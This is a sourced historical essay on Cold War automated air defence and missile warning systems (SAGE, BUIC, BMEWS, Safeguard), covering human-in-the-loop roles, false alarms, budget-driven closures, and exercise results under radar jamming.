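# Why early automated command and warning systems were retired or overridden

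## The early systems and what each was allowed to decide

Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union built networks of radars, satellites and computers to detect an air or missile attack and help direct the response. The first large one, the American Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), tracked aircraft and guided interceptors from 1958 until 1983, when the US Air Force closed it after earlier cutbacks. Missile warning networks followed in both countries from the 1960s. These networks gave false warnings of attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983, but officers rejected the warnings and both governments kept the networks running. The systems differed in how much of the work a machine did and where a person had to step in.

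### The bomber threat

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with filter papers that carried abnormal amounts of radioactive debris. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days before, about three years earlier than American intelligence expected, and had bombers able to reach the United States over the Arctic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew out of the American reaction, a committee under the physicist George Valley worked out in 1950 that a bomber crew would detect a ground radar's signals before the radar could detect the bomber. The crew could then drop below the beam, and would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey. The existing radars stood so far apart that a low-flying aircraft could find a clear path to almost any American city. The only remedy available in 1950 was to place many more radars close together,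 which meant merging their reports fast enough to be of use.

Before SAGE, people tracked aircraft by hand. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), which covers a later backup for SAGE, describes a radar operator calling out the range and bearing of each moving echo to a plotter, who marked it on a large upright board. Staff then compared the track with flight plans on file and passed it to neighbouring centres by voice. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's once-secret history from the Air Force's Air Defense Command, reports estimates that the defences would stop between 5 and 30 per cent of attacking bombers.

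Automation had serious opponents. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that a defence able to stop a quarter of the attackers was already highly capable, and that spending massively to improve on it could leave too little money for the bomber force. In August the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon. By October the National Security Council had approved a programme of air defence improvements, including automation, that was estimated to cost $20 billion over five years.

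The first direction center, a building whose computer tracked aircraft and controlled weapons for one sector, opened in New Jersey in July 1958. At full deployment, three combat centers supervised 24 direction centers, according to *The SAGE Story* by MITRE, the company that took over the engineering. *Sage*, a paper by three of the system's engineers, Everett, Zraket and Bennington, reports that each direction center had a staff of more than a hundred and a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes. The computer consisted of two identical machines, one working and one on standby, ready to take over within seconds.

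### One aircraft, from radar to interceptor

Hemphill's *NORAD Breeds Electronic Watchdog* (*Canadian Aviation*, February 1959) follows a single aircraft through the system. A long-range radar registered an echo. A photoelectric cell above the radar screen picked it up, and equipment at the site turned it into a digital message and sent it down a telephone line. The computer converted range and bearing into a position on the sector's map, linked later echoes into a track, and labelled the track "pending" if it needed identifying, all before anyone had touched a control. For the altitude, the computer sent a request to the radar site, where the height-finding antenna swung round automatically, but an operator made the fine adjustment and pressed a button to send the reading.

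Identification needed more human work. Flight plans came in by teletype, and clerks punched them onto cards for the computer. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), programs then continuously compared the plans with the radar tracks, and some aircraft carried equipment that identified them automatically. An Identification Officer made the final decision and had one minute to do so. If no flight plan fitted by then, the officer had to mark the track "unknown" by pointing a light gun at it on the screen and setting switches on the console. The unknown track then went to the people who controlled the weapons.

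A Senior Director gave an intruder's track to a Weapons Director, who called up a display of the squadrons with aircraft ready, the points at which each could meet the intruder, and the time each would take. The Weapons Director chose a squadron and ordered it to take off. The computer then calculated the interceptor's heading and kept revising it. Its instructions went to the aircrew either directly by radio data link or through an Intercept Director. The Weapons Director chose the tactics, while the Intercept Director monitored the pursuit and afterwards switched the computer to calculating the route home. Hemphill adds that the computer could steer an anti-aircraft missile in much the same way.

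SAGE's engineers deliberately left some decisions to people. Everett and colleagues thought people were better than computers at recognising certain patterns, and they wanted operators above all for tactical judgments, including identifying aircraft and committing weapons. This arrangement is now usually called having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. But the computer had already assembled the track and calculated the options from which the Weapons Director chose. A mistake at this stage could often be corrected. Under the old manual system, commanders sometimes sent up an interceptor just to help identify an aircraft, and a SAGE crew that found an airliner could turn back.

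### Warning of missiles

By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had moved from aircraft to missiles, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out. Faster computers would not have been enough to adapt it, because bomber warning existed to alert and direct the defences, and there were hardly any defences against missiles. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, traces how officials redefined the purpose of warning during the 1960s. It was now meant to help the retaliatory forces survive and give national leaders time to decide. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, could send up its bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back, but it could not recall missiles after launch.

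The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a set of very large radars in Greenland, Alaska and the United Kingdom. The first began operating in September 1960. BMEWS could detect missiles about 3,000 miles away and estimate how many warheads were coming and roughly when and where they would land. Because it faced north, it was no help against missiles from submarines off the coasts, so the Air Force adapted eight old SAGE radars to cover those approaches. From 1971, satellites with infrared sensors could detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. They were attractive partly for the extra minutes of warning and partly because radars alone provided so little information. Wainstein and colleagues report that in exercises using only radar warning, leaders had to choose a response knowing little more than a rough count of incoming warheads and where they might land.

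*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the warning chain at the time. Sensors fed data to computers, which passed it to four command posts: the joint US-Canadian command NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four. The other sensors, including BMEWS, sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, a duty officer at SAC therefore had two displays to compare, one fed directly by the sensors and one fed through NORAD.

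When the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, officers conferred in up to three steps. Duty officers began with a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and participants could order early measures to protect the forces. The third step, a missile attack conference, would have added the president, but none had been called by October 1980.

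The Soviet network developed later. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, thinks that its first two warning radars, in service from 1970, mainly supported Moscow's missile defences. A plan to combine radars and satellites, so that Soviet forces could launch before incoming missiles landed, dates only from about 1972. Satellites and over-the-horizon radars would detect launches, and other radars would track the missiles as they approached. The over-the-horizon radars worked less well than hoped and played no significant part. Podvig argues that, in practice, Soviet planners wanted a system that would detect an attack large enough to threaten their ability to retaliate. The system could never detect isolated launches or cover every possible launch area, and the planners did not require it to.

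### Four tasks

A machine in a system like these can do up to four things: detect an object against background noise, assess what the object is and whether it is a threat, recommend a response, and act by carrying out the response.

| System | Detect | Assess | Recommend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual air defence before SAGE | Person watching a radar screen | People | People | People |
| SAGE | Machine | Machine compares tracks with flight plans; officer identifies | Machine calculates possible interceptions | Officer orders take-off; machine then guides the aircraft |
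| US missile warning, 1980 | Machine | Machine estimates the attack; officers judge whether it is real | Officers in conference | People |
| Soviet missile warning, early 1980s | Machine, for a large attack | Machine raises the alert; officers could reject it, as in 1983 | Unclear | Outside the warning system, which only supplied information |

SAGE, the oldest computer system here, went furthest along the scale. The missile warning computers dealt with a far more dangerous weapon and had a narrower job. The United States still seems to follow that pattern. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 order from US Strategic Command, today's nuclear command, that gives the warning system three roles: detecting an event, distinguishing threats from harmless events, and notifying command centers. All three fall under detecting and assessing.

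The table records formal authority, but practice could be looser. Hart and Goldwater insist that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could direct any action. Yet by their own account, until the alarms of June 1980 the SAC duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of missile attack, which left the officer very little to decide. Podvig argues more generally that with so few minutes available, the procedures for assessing and responding to a warning have to be almost automatic.

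### Two errors and a cross-check

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared signals that resemble a missile's, lowering a given sensor's threshold to catch more launches tends to send more false alarms to command posts, and raising it makes a missed launch more likely. According to the 2011 order that Hayes analyses, this balance can be adjusted, but false reports will never disappear. The order also sets the balance by type of weapon. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, since troops have so little time to react. For an attack on North America, the order requires warning that is unambiguous as well as timely.

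Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. This is the idea behind dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should both detect an attack. Light that an infrared satellite mistakes for a missile should not show up on radar. Hart and Goldwater call this rule fundamental to the American design, and the Soviet plan of 1972 included a second layer of sensors for the same reason. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US military still requires two different sources to confirm an incoming missile before it retaliates.

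Waiting for confirmation used up time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites could give perhaps 27 minutes' warning and BMEWS about 15, so an officer who waited for the radars to confirm what the satellites had detected lost roughly 12 minutes. The adapted SAGE radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines. Everything else had to happen in the time that remained, including the conferences and any decision to launch under attack, which means firing missiles while the enemy's are still in flight. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the United States gained a rudimentary ability to do this with BMEWS and a more robust one with the satellites.

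Using sensors that work on different physical principles guards against sensing errors, but not against faults in the computers and circuits that carry the reports onward. BMEWS data, for example, reached SAC only through NORAD.

### Retirement and override

Retirement means closing a system for good, whether or not another automated system replaces it. Override means setting aside a machine's output in one case while keeping the machine in service. An early override occurred on 5 October 1960, five days after the BMEWS radar in Greenland began work, when echoes from the rising moon appeared as a possible missile threat. The system had predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later improved the filtering to prevent a recurrence.

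The same thing happened on a larger scale after 1980. The GAO, Congress's auditing office, testified in 1985 that the Pentagon had kept its warning system and spent more than $16 million on repairs, test procedures and facilities. An override is therefore poor evidence that anyone had stopped trusting a machine. It may even have kept the machine in service longer by exposing a fault that engineers could fix. Retirement needs a different explanation, since a system can be shut down while working as designed.

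### What the records can show

Podvig found very little information about how Soviet planners meant to connect the radars of the late 1960s to the command of nuclear forces. American files on missile warning are fuller but incomplete. Hart and Goldwater wrote a classified and a public version of their report, and the public version does not give the flight time of a submarine's missile. The government released the 2011 order in 2018 with passages blacked out. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of when a faulty computer or circuit sent out false data, though its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year.

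Air defence is better documented. The study by Wainstein and others was released under a freedom of information request in 1992, and McMullen's history cites the letters, schedules and cost estimates from the Air Force's arguments over SAGE while it was still building the system.

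## Planning and budget records: why SAGE and Safeguard were closed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, nine months before the first SAGE direction center opened. A country that could launch a satellite could expect to build a rocket that carried a warhead between continents. McMullen's *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, another once-secret history from Air Defense Command, traces SAGE's difficulties to that launch. SAGE was easy to destroy with ballistic missiles, and it could not help to shoot them down because it could not detect them.

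### Missiles would arrive first

The Air Force's direction centers were large, conspicuous concrete blockhouses. They could withstand a blast pressure of about 5 pounds per square inch, roughly enough to bring down an ordinary house. McMullen thought a few missiles could cripple the country's defences against bombers.

*BUIC III System Analysis* points out that many direction centers also stood near SAC's bomber bases, which Soviet missiles would hit in any case. A Soviet attack could therefore destroy much of SAGE without targeting it. The missiles would land hours before the bombers arrived, so the computers meant to track the bombers would already be gone.

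The Air Force was already building less than it had planned. A plan of June 1959 divided the United States and Canada into 27 sectors. By December 1961 there were 22, and the Air Force had dropped the centers intended for Denver, Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio and Albuquerque. (Counts of the finished direction centers range from 22 to 24.) Wainstein and colleagues attribute the cutbacks in bomber warning at the end of the 1950s partly to mounting costs and construction problems. They also say the expected arrival of missiles increased the armed forces' long-standing ambivalence about whether air defence was worth the money. Spending on missile warning rose over the same years.

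### The Super Combat Centers

The first remedy was to build stronger control centers. In the spring of 1958 IBM announced a computer that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and claimed that it would run seven times as fast as the SAGE machine. It would also be much smaller, which made it practical to consider putting control centers underground.

A study group drawn from several Air Force agencies produced a plan that November. It proposed ten "Super Combat Centers", nine in the United States and one in Canada, each supervising two to four direction centers. A Super Combat Center could take over the work of any of its direction centers that failed, or of all of them at once. The buildings would withstand at least 100 pounds per square inch, which the planners doubled in 1959. Protection against missiles would raise the cost through the fiscal year ending in June 1964 by about 12 per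 cent, from $2.195 billion for SAGE as the Air Force was then building it to $2.467 billion.

Air Force headquarters approved the idea in February 1959, but the Army's Corps of Engineers could not promise the buildings in time and nobody had settled how strong they should be. A revised plan appeared on 19 June, the same day the Department of Defense published its own plan, which cut the ten centers to seven. Congress had demanded the department's plan after the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, admitted that he could not decide on air defence. In December the Air Force found that its next budget would not cover two of the centers it still wanted, and the department stopped buying any equipment for them.

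Around 1 February 1960, a Defense Department study recommended leaving all of SAGE unprotected because of the cost of hardening it. Air Defense Command and NORAD replied within two weeks that the unprotected version would cost more. This contradicted the November 1958 estimate, and McMullen does not explain what had changed. The two commands conceded that the protected version would not be ready until mid-1965, more than a year after the unprotected one.

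On 30 March 1960 the Air Force told NORAD that it had cancelled all the Super Combat Centers. It cited "severe resource limitations" and higher-priority military needs, and described the decision as part of wider cuts in defences against manned aircraft. The competing needs probably mattered at least as much as the shortage of resources. By 1960 the department no longer considered stopping bombers one of its most urgent tasks. If it had, an extra 12 per cent would not have been much for a system that would otherwise be lost in the first half hour of a war.

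### Useful until the battle began

The cancellation left SAGE as exposed as before. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress for money for a manual backup. Although the last direction center had not yet opened, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the Pentagon's research and engineering office about the advantages and disadvantages of running SAGE as planned, supplementing it, or closing it.

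The office answered in May. It advised McNamara to keep SAGE only as a "pre-battle" system and to move much of the money intended for better radars into a backup that could survive an attack. Under this plan, SAGE would track and identify aircraft in peacetime and in a crisis, but another system would have to direct the interceptors once missiles had landed.

The backup plan became Back-Up Interceptor Control, or BUIC. Its designers gave up on strong buildings and relied on numbers and distance, placing small control centers at existing radar stations at least 15 miles from any expected target. NORAD wanted 70 centers with computers, in effect a smaller SAGE to back up the original, while Air Defense Command wanted 29. They settled on 34, and the Defense Department approved the plan in March 1962.

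BUIC came in two phases. In the first, people would track aircraft and direct interceptors by hand with equipment the Air Force already owned, so this phase could start within the year. In the second, each station would get a transistorised computer from the Burroughs Corporation that could take data from five radars, follow 40 aircraft and control ten interceptions at a time. The manual phase began limited operation in December 1962, only in the United States because Canada had not yet agreed to take part.

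The money for BUIC came largely out of the existing radar network. The Air Force cut its order for one new search radar from 17 to 12 and its order for a height-finding radar from 50 to 24. With other reductions, it expected to free about $100 million for BUIC. The last SAGE center, at Sioux City, opened in December 1961. McMullen finds it ironic that the Air Force completed SAGE at about the time it settled its plans for fighting on without it.

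### The first closures

In November 1962 McNamara proposed closing ten direction centers and 22 long-range radars, which would save $100 million a year in running costs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the cuts were too deep and came too early. McNamara then proposed closing only six direction centers and 17 radars by mid-1964, and Kennedy approved.

Air Defense Command saw no benefit in waiting. The San Francisco, Minot and Spokane sectors had closed by early September 1963, and Sault Ste. Marie followed by 1 October. The Minot center had lasted less than two years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' short history, *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*, SAC had taken control of the base as its work there grew. In September 1964, Air Force Magazine (1964) counted fifteen air defence sectors in the United States, which agrees with McMullen's figures if the one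 remaining Canadian sector is excluded.

In September 1963 Air Force headquarters warned Air Defense Command that it might lose four more direction centers. General John Gerhart, who commanded the American forces assigned to continental air defence, protested strongly. When SAGE lost a center, a neighbouring one could take over its sector, but four more closures would remove nearly all of that ability. BUIC was no substitute, because its designers had meant it to support a complete SAGE. By mid-1965 BUIC would have ten computerised stations, which together could control about 100 interceptions, enough for less than a tenth of the available weapons.

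Gerhart was in effect asking the Pentagon to keep what it had until it had something better, and delays soon strengthened his case. Burroughs was due to deliver its first computer to a BUIC station in January 1964, but the computer did not arrive until September, and the station was not expected to be operational for another year.

McNamara saw the centers' purpose differently. In January 1963 he had told the Air Force that he wanted a "low fixed-cost ground environment" that could grow or shrink with the threat from bombers. If Soviet missiles were going to destroy a direction center before the bombers arrived, the number of interceptors it could control in peacetime mattered little in the battle. Gerhart's figures did not counter this argument, but they did show that the backup was very small. The 1961 review supported him on this, since it had recommended a backup that could fight.

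In November 1964 the Defense Department decided to keep twelve direction centers, close Los Angeles and Reno by mid-1966, and close New York and Chicago by mid-1968. A year earlier Air Defense Command had said that, if it had to lose sites, it would prefer to give up Los Angeles, New York, Chicago and two of the combat centers that supervised them. The department's planned closures included all five. The protests had delayed the closures somewhat and given the command some influence over which sites closed.

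### Why the rest stayed open until 1983

Planners expected to lose SAGE at the start of a war, but it stayed in service for another two decades, partly because the Pentagon kept declining to pay for a replacement. Air Defense Command and NORAD proposed several replacements in the early 1960s, and McMullen records what happened to them.

| Proposal | What it would have done | What the Pentagon decided |
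|---|---|---|
| TRACE, September 1962 | Replace SAGE with 38 movable computer units, each shifting at random among three sites | McNamara praised its imagination but would fund nothing beyond BUIC |
| Improved BUIC, 1963 | Replace SAGE with larger BUIC computers at 46 sites | Deferred until it was clear how military and civil radars would merge and what defence the country needed |
| AWACS, 1962–65 | Direct interceptors from 42 aircraft carrying radar | Postponed beyond 1970, with experts divided on whether airborne radar could work over land |
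| PAGE, 1964 | Replace SAGE with 39 sets of new computers | Rejected, because SAGE with BUIC would be about as effective for considerably less money |

The decision on PAGE shows the reasoning most clearly. The new computers were better and easier to disperse, but officials in McNamara's office thought they might cost $200 million, and the Air Force had already paid for SAGE. The department could avoid the purchase and reduce its running costs by closing some SAGE centers and adding a modest backup to the others. It therefore made SAGE the primary system until at least mid-1969. Bomber defence was a low priority, which had led the Pentagon to close some direction centers and also made it unwilling to buy replacements for the rest.

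FortWiki, a wiki on military posts, gives the fullest account of the later closures. Further rounds in 1966 and 1969 left only six of the 23 SAGE direction centers open. These six covered increasingly large areas with their original vacuum-tube computers.

SAGE also lasted because part of its work did not depend on stopping a bomber attack. In August 1973 the defense secretary formally dropped the requirement to defend the country against strategic bombers. According to FAS's *Phasing Out*, a history of the Army's air defense command, the remaining forces were to concentrate on warning of a bomber attack and controlling the country's airspace. The decision sharply cut the number of interceptors and retired the Army's anti-aircraft missiles outside Florida. But both remaining tasks still required tracking aircraft and picking out unknown ones, which SAGE did.

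The Army command fought the decision with an argument much like Gerhart's. Pentagon analysts held that the bomber threat had fallen sharply and that missiles would destroy the air defences of cities at the outset. The command replied that the Soviet bomber force had stayed about the same size, and that without the defences an attacker could send bombers against little or no resistance. The command lost because the defences could not stop missiles, and by its own figures the Soviet Union had 1,424 launchers for intercontinental missiles at the end of 1971 and fewer than 200 heavy bombers and tankers.

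The Joint Surveillance System replaced SAGE, combining the radars of the Air Force and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs civil air traffic control. According to FortWiki, it had 46 radar sites when it was completed in 1983. In 1964, Air Defense Command had listed 131 radars in the United States that it considered indispensable until 1970. The new sites reported to four American control centers with modern computers, and Canada had two more centers. By then, SAGE's computers were outdated and increasingly expensive to maintain.

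The FAS history of SAGE puts the changeover in 1979, but the dates of individual centers support 1983. FortWiki's *Tyndall JSS ROCC* reports that the new center in Florida became operational on 1 March 1983, and FortWiki's *SAGE Direction Centers* reports that the Canadian center at North Bay closed on 1 July. In 1963 the Pentagon had deferred Improved BUIC partly to see how the civil and military radars would merge, and twenty years later that merger made it possible to close SAGE.

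McNamara closed SAGE direction centers in the 1960s because he wanted to spend less on defence against bombers. The Air Force retired the last SAGE computers in 1983 because newer ones could do the same work.

### Safeguard

Safeguard, which was designed to shoot down ballistic missiles, is a useful comparison with SAGE because it was newer, worked much faster and closed almost as soon as it was ready.

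Safeguard's only finished site, in North Dakota, protected 150 American land-based missiles. A large radar facing north could detect warheads about 1,800 miles away, which left six minutes to plan the defence. Computers worked out where the warheads were heading and passed the results to a second radar, which controlled the interceptors. Long-range Spartan missiles would intercept warheads above the atmosphere, and short-range Sprints would intercept any that got through. Both interceptors carried nuclear warheads.

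Safeguard had been in political difficulty from the start. Brookings' *missile defense* puts the expected cost of the whole system at $10.3 billion. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. The United States had planned twelve sites, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited it and the Soviet Union to two each, with 100 interceptors at a site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. FAS adds that some senators had supported a limited expansion mainly to induce the Soviet Union to negotiate, a reason that no longer applied once the treaty was signed.

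Safeguard's first interceptors were ready on 1 April 1975, and the site became fully operational on 1 October. The next day the House of Representatives voted to shut it down. In November the Senate agreed to close everything except the long-range radar. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, President Gerald Ford signed the final bill on 9 February 1976. *MSR Deactivation* records that the computer for the site's other radar was unplugged the following afternoon. By then the government had spent between $5 billion and $6 billion on Safeguard.

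The Pentagon had been preparing to wind the site down for two years before the vote, although the vote's speed makes it look like a sudden loss of confidence. In the summer of 1973 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the Army to plan for reduced operations in fiscal year 1977, which under the calendar then in force would begin on 1 July 1976. FAS and Brookings both report that defence officials had already chosen that date for deactivating the site. The accounts differ on whether Schlesinger meant a reduction or a full closure. Either way, the Army expected about a year of full operation, mainly to learn how to install, test and run a missile defence, but Congress ended the experiment a few months early.

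The recorded objections to Safeguard were about what it could protect. Pentagon studies that reached the House Appropriations Committee in September 1975 had found that Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could overwhelm it. Safeguard had at most 100 interceptors, while by FAS's count the Soviet Union already had more than 300 of its largest multiple-warhead missile in 1970.

Safeguard's radars were a second weakness. Its designers had first planned a light defence of the whole country, using a few large, powerful radars. President Nixon then assigned the system to protect missile silos, but the design kept those radars. An attacker could destroy them directly or blind them with nuclear explosions, and the interceptors were useless without them. SAGE had a similar weakness because it also relied on a small number of conspicuous buildings that an enemy could hit first.

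Congress kept the long-range radar, and the armed forces modified it to give early warning and assess an attack. Safeguard thus ended as the air defences had in 1973, with the detection and assessment systems still in service and most or all of the weapons retired. The stated reasons concern the number of Soviet warheads and the weakness of the radars. A defence with people making every decision would have faced both problems, so these reasons don't support reading the outcome as a decision to let machines warn but not shoot.

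### Did distrust of automation play a part?

If officials had closed SAGE and Safeguard because they distrusted computers, the records should contain evidence of it, such as complaints about false tracks or about officers losing control of their weapons, or a decision to return a computer's work to people permanently.

Automation caused unease when the Air Force adopted SAGE in the early 1950s. According to Rozee's *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015), the choice between SAGE and a rival system, ADIS, became a struggle over the Air Force's place in an age of automation. Supporters of SAGE had to worry about whether it would suit the way generals liked to command. In Rozee's account, they won through salesmanship, bullying and inside connections. McMullen's account of the later decisions to cut SAGE back doesn't mention this unease.

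Three decisions that look like a return to manual methods were arrangements for fighting on after SAGE had been destroyed. The letter that cancelled the Super Combat Centers suggested directing interceptors from 60 manual radar stations after an attack. A few months later the Air Force refused to supply automatic data links for NORAD's emergency control centers, and the first phase of BUIC was entirely manual. Manual stations had the advantage that many already existed away from the main targets. The planners chose computers as soon as there was money for something better, and the Pentagon had approved the manual phase of BUIC as a stopgap.

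The officials who resisted new computers objected to the cost. Eugene Fubini, the research official who examined PAGE in 1964, doubted its cost figures, and his staff suggested buying it in stages. His office's staged plan would eventually have put new computers in every SAGE center. The generals who opposed the closures wanted more automation, and McNamara, who ordered the closures, paid for BUIC's computers. In 1983 the Air Force again replaced old computers with new ones.

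The recorded reasons for closing Safeguard do not include a fear that the system would fire by mistake or that its operators could not control it. Safeguard might have been expected to make officials nervous about automation, perhaps more than SAGE, because it used computers to aim nuclear-armed interceptors with six minutes to spare. It had proved very reliable for such a complex system.

These records are limited evidence of motives. Budget papers contain the arguments that officials thought would persuade other officials, and a general who disliked computers might well have found it easier to complain about the cost. McMullen's history also stops in mid-1965, so the closures of 1966 and 1969 are much less well documented than those of 1963. Still, both sides of the argument asked for more computers, which makes a hidden distrust of automation hard to believe.

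By the early 1970s, Pentagon analysts were calling the air defence force costly and ineffective, and the Army command cited test results to dispute this. They disagreed about how many bombers would get through, regardless of whether people or computers directed the interceptors.

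## Exercises and trials: how well the systems worked

The Air Force could at least partly test how many bombers would get past SAGE by sending its own. SAGE did badly in these tests, and most of the results stayed secret until 1997. Its poor performance might explain the closures better than the arrival of Soviet missiles does.

### Sky Shield

General Earle Partridge, who commanded NORAD in the late 1950s, planned the first live test of the whole continental defence for September 1959. The plan fell through days beforehand, and would-be participants were advised to destroy all records. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, American and Canadian officials agreed on a replacement that November. It became a series of three exercises called Sky Shield.

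The US and Canadian governments grounded civil aircraft for each exercise, for six hours on 10 September 1960, twelve on 14 October 1961, and five and a half on 2 September 1962. According to NORAD's once-secret history of its efforts against radar jamming through 1962, they did this so the attackers could jam as much as they liked.

The attackers were mostly SAC's own B-47 and B-52 bombers. In 1960, 310 of them came in at high and low altitude, and about 360 interceptors flew 1,129 sorties to meet them. In 1961, B-47s flew in low and scattered chaff (metal-coated fibre that reflects radar), while B-52s crossed Canada at around 40,000 feet. Eight British Vulcans flew above them at 56,000 feet. An interceptor found the first Vulcan, and the other seven landed in Newfoundland unopposed. The 1962 exercise also used 319 small military jets to test how fast controllers could clear civil aircraft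 from the sky.

Nearly half of the low-flying aircraft escaped detection. Of the aircraft that radar did detect, 40 per cent then evaded tracking by changing their formation or altitude. If both figures apply to the low-flying aircraft, the defenders could follow only about three in ten. SAGE tracked less than a third of the total distance flown within radar coverage. Smithsonian magazine reports that, overall, the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers. *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II*, a page by the Air National Guard's 142nd Wing, gives about 25 per cent for the 1961 exercise alone, but its wording is so close to the magazine's that it is probably not separate evidence.

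Vandenberg had told Congress in 1953 that a defence able to stop a quarter of attacking bombers was highly capable. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), a public talk by Earnest, Wong and Edwards, Edwards puts the best rate in earlier air warfare at about 10 per cent, in the Battle of Britain. That was enough to win in 1940, but half a dozen bombers getting through with nuclear weapons would have been a catastrophe.

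SAGE's score fell within the 5 to 30 per cent estimated for the manual defences, so it showed no clear improvement over them. The comparison is rough, because it sets exercise results against estimates and because SAGE was still unfinished. McMullen's *The Aerospace Defense Command and Antibomber Defense 1946-1972* (1973) reports 16 working direction centers at the end of 1960, and the last one opened two months after the second Sky Shield.

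When reporters asked for a score in 1961, Partridge's successor, Laurence Kuter, would not give one. He said the exercise was for training people, not a contest. The Department of Defense would not acknowledge that it had measured the results in any detail. NORAD gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff an exhaustive report and then filed it in a secure archive. About 25 years later, the department ruled that NORAD could refuse freedom of information requests because the command belonged to two countries.

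### How jamming defeated automatic tracking

A radar measures distance by timing an echo and gets the bearing from the direction its antenna is pointing. SAGE's computer needed both to follow an aircraft.

A jammer broke this process by transmitting noise on the radar's own frequency. The noise drowned out the echo, so the radar could not time it to measure distance. Some of the noise also entered from the sides of the antenna's beam, which blurred the bearing. With no distances and poor bearings, the tracking programs would not have worked, according to Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE at MIT from 1956 to 1960. His account appears on *Stories about SAGE*, a web page of veterans' accounts collected by Ed Thelen.

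Chaff instead gave the radar too many echoes. Too much data was a problem for SAGE even in peacetime. Chris McWilliams, who worked at its consoles, recalls on the same page that the computer took longer to run through its program as data built up. When a run reached 15 seconds, the crew started dumping data. They tried to avoid this by letting in only the data they needed for the task.

Operators had several ways to respond by hand:

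- They could change the radar's frequency. One older set had five frequencies and a switch to choose between them, so the jammer's operator had to keep searching for the right one.
- At sites that had an anti-jamming console, an officer could look at the unprocessed radar picture and choose the receiver settings that left the most visible.
- They could take over the tracking, following echoes on the screen themselves. In Sky Shield, chaff forced SAGE crews to do this, and the bombers stayed hidden until they were well past the point where they could have released their weapons.
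- They could use the jamming itself. A jammer gives away its direction, and lines drawn from two radar sites cross at its position, although several jammers at once also produce false crossings. SAGE's project office recommended an operator-controlled display for following jammers in this way, to be ready by mid-1962.

Radar operators could avoid jamming by changing frequency as long as jammers were slow to retune. In the mid-1950s a new tube, the carcinotron, let jammers cover a wide band of frequencies at once, which left operators with no clear frequency to switch to.

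In 1961 and 1962, NORAD ran a series of tests called Deep River to measure how well SAGE could follow a moderate-sized force of bombers at high altitude. The series consisted of 12 missions, each flown by 30 to 40 SAC aircraft.

| Conditions | SAGE's surveillance, as NORAD judged it |
|---|---|
| No jamming | Practically 100 per cent effective |
| Moderate jamming of single frequencies, with chaff | Slightly impaired, mainly by the chaff |
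| Carcinotron jamming across a wide band | Seriously impaired |
| Either kind of jamming, with skilful manoeuvres | Impaired further |

Earnest goes further than these results when he calls SAGE a system designed to work only in peacetime. He also thinks a much simpler system would have done better in an attack, but the manual system's record gives him little support. In October 1956 and January 1957, before any direction center opened, SAC flew newly equipped bombers through the American defences. The bombers jammed the radars completely, and ground controllers could hardly direct any interceptions. Automation probably added a weakness of its own, since a person can make some use of a partial or cluttered picture that a tracking program cannot, but the main weakness was in the radars that both systems relied on.

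### What a mock attack leaves out

Kuter said that flight-safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions and battle damage had distorted many of Sky Shield's results. He was right, although most of the known distortions favoured the defenders, who knew the date of the exercise. NORAD counted anything below 5,000 feet as low-level flight, but acknowledged that a real enemy would fly even lower, where NORAD's radar coverage was weakest. SAC had designed its jammers against Soviet radars, so many did not match NORAD's frequencies.

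Other distortions made the defenders' task harder. Some bombers flew lower than their orders allowed or strayed from their assigned routes, and the defenders had to send up reserve aircraft to identify them. The safety rules probably also held back the interceptors.

The trade magazine *Aerospace Management* alleged in December 1961 that the Air Force had kept its supersonic B-58 bomber out of the second Sky Shield to make the defences look good and to have an excuse to spend less on the B-58. McMullen repeats the charge without endorsing it. Leaving out the fastest bomber would have raised the defenders' score whatever the motive.

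All this makes a bad result more informative than a good one. Defences that lost track of bombers on a date announced weeks ahead were unlikely to have done better in a surprise attack. A high score mainly shows that crews and machines could work together under that day's conditions. Neither result helps assess the threat from missiles, because in Sky Shield every direction center was still standing when the bombers arrived.

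### The controllers' recollections

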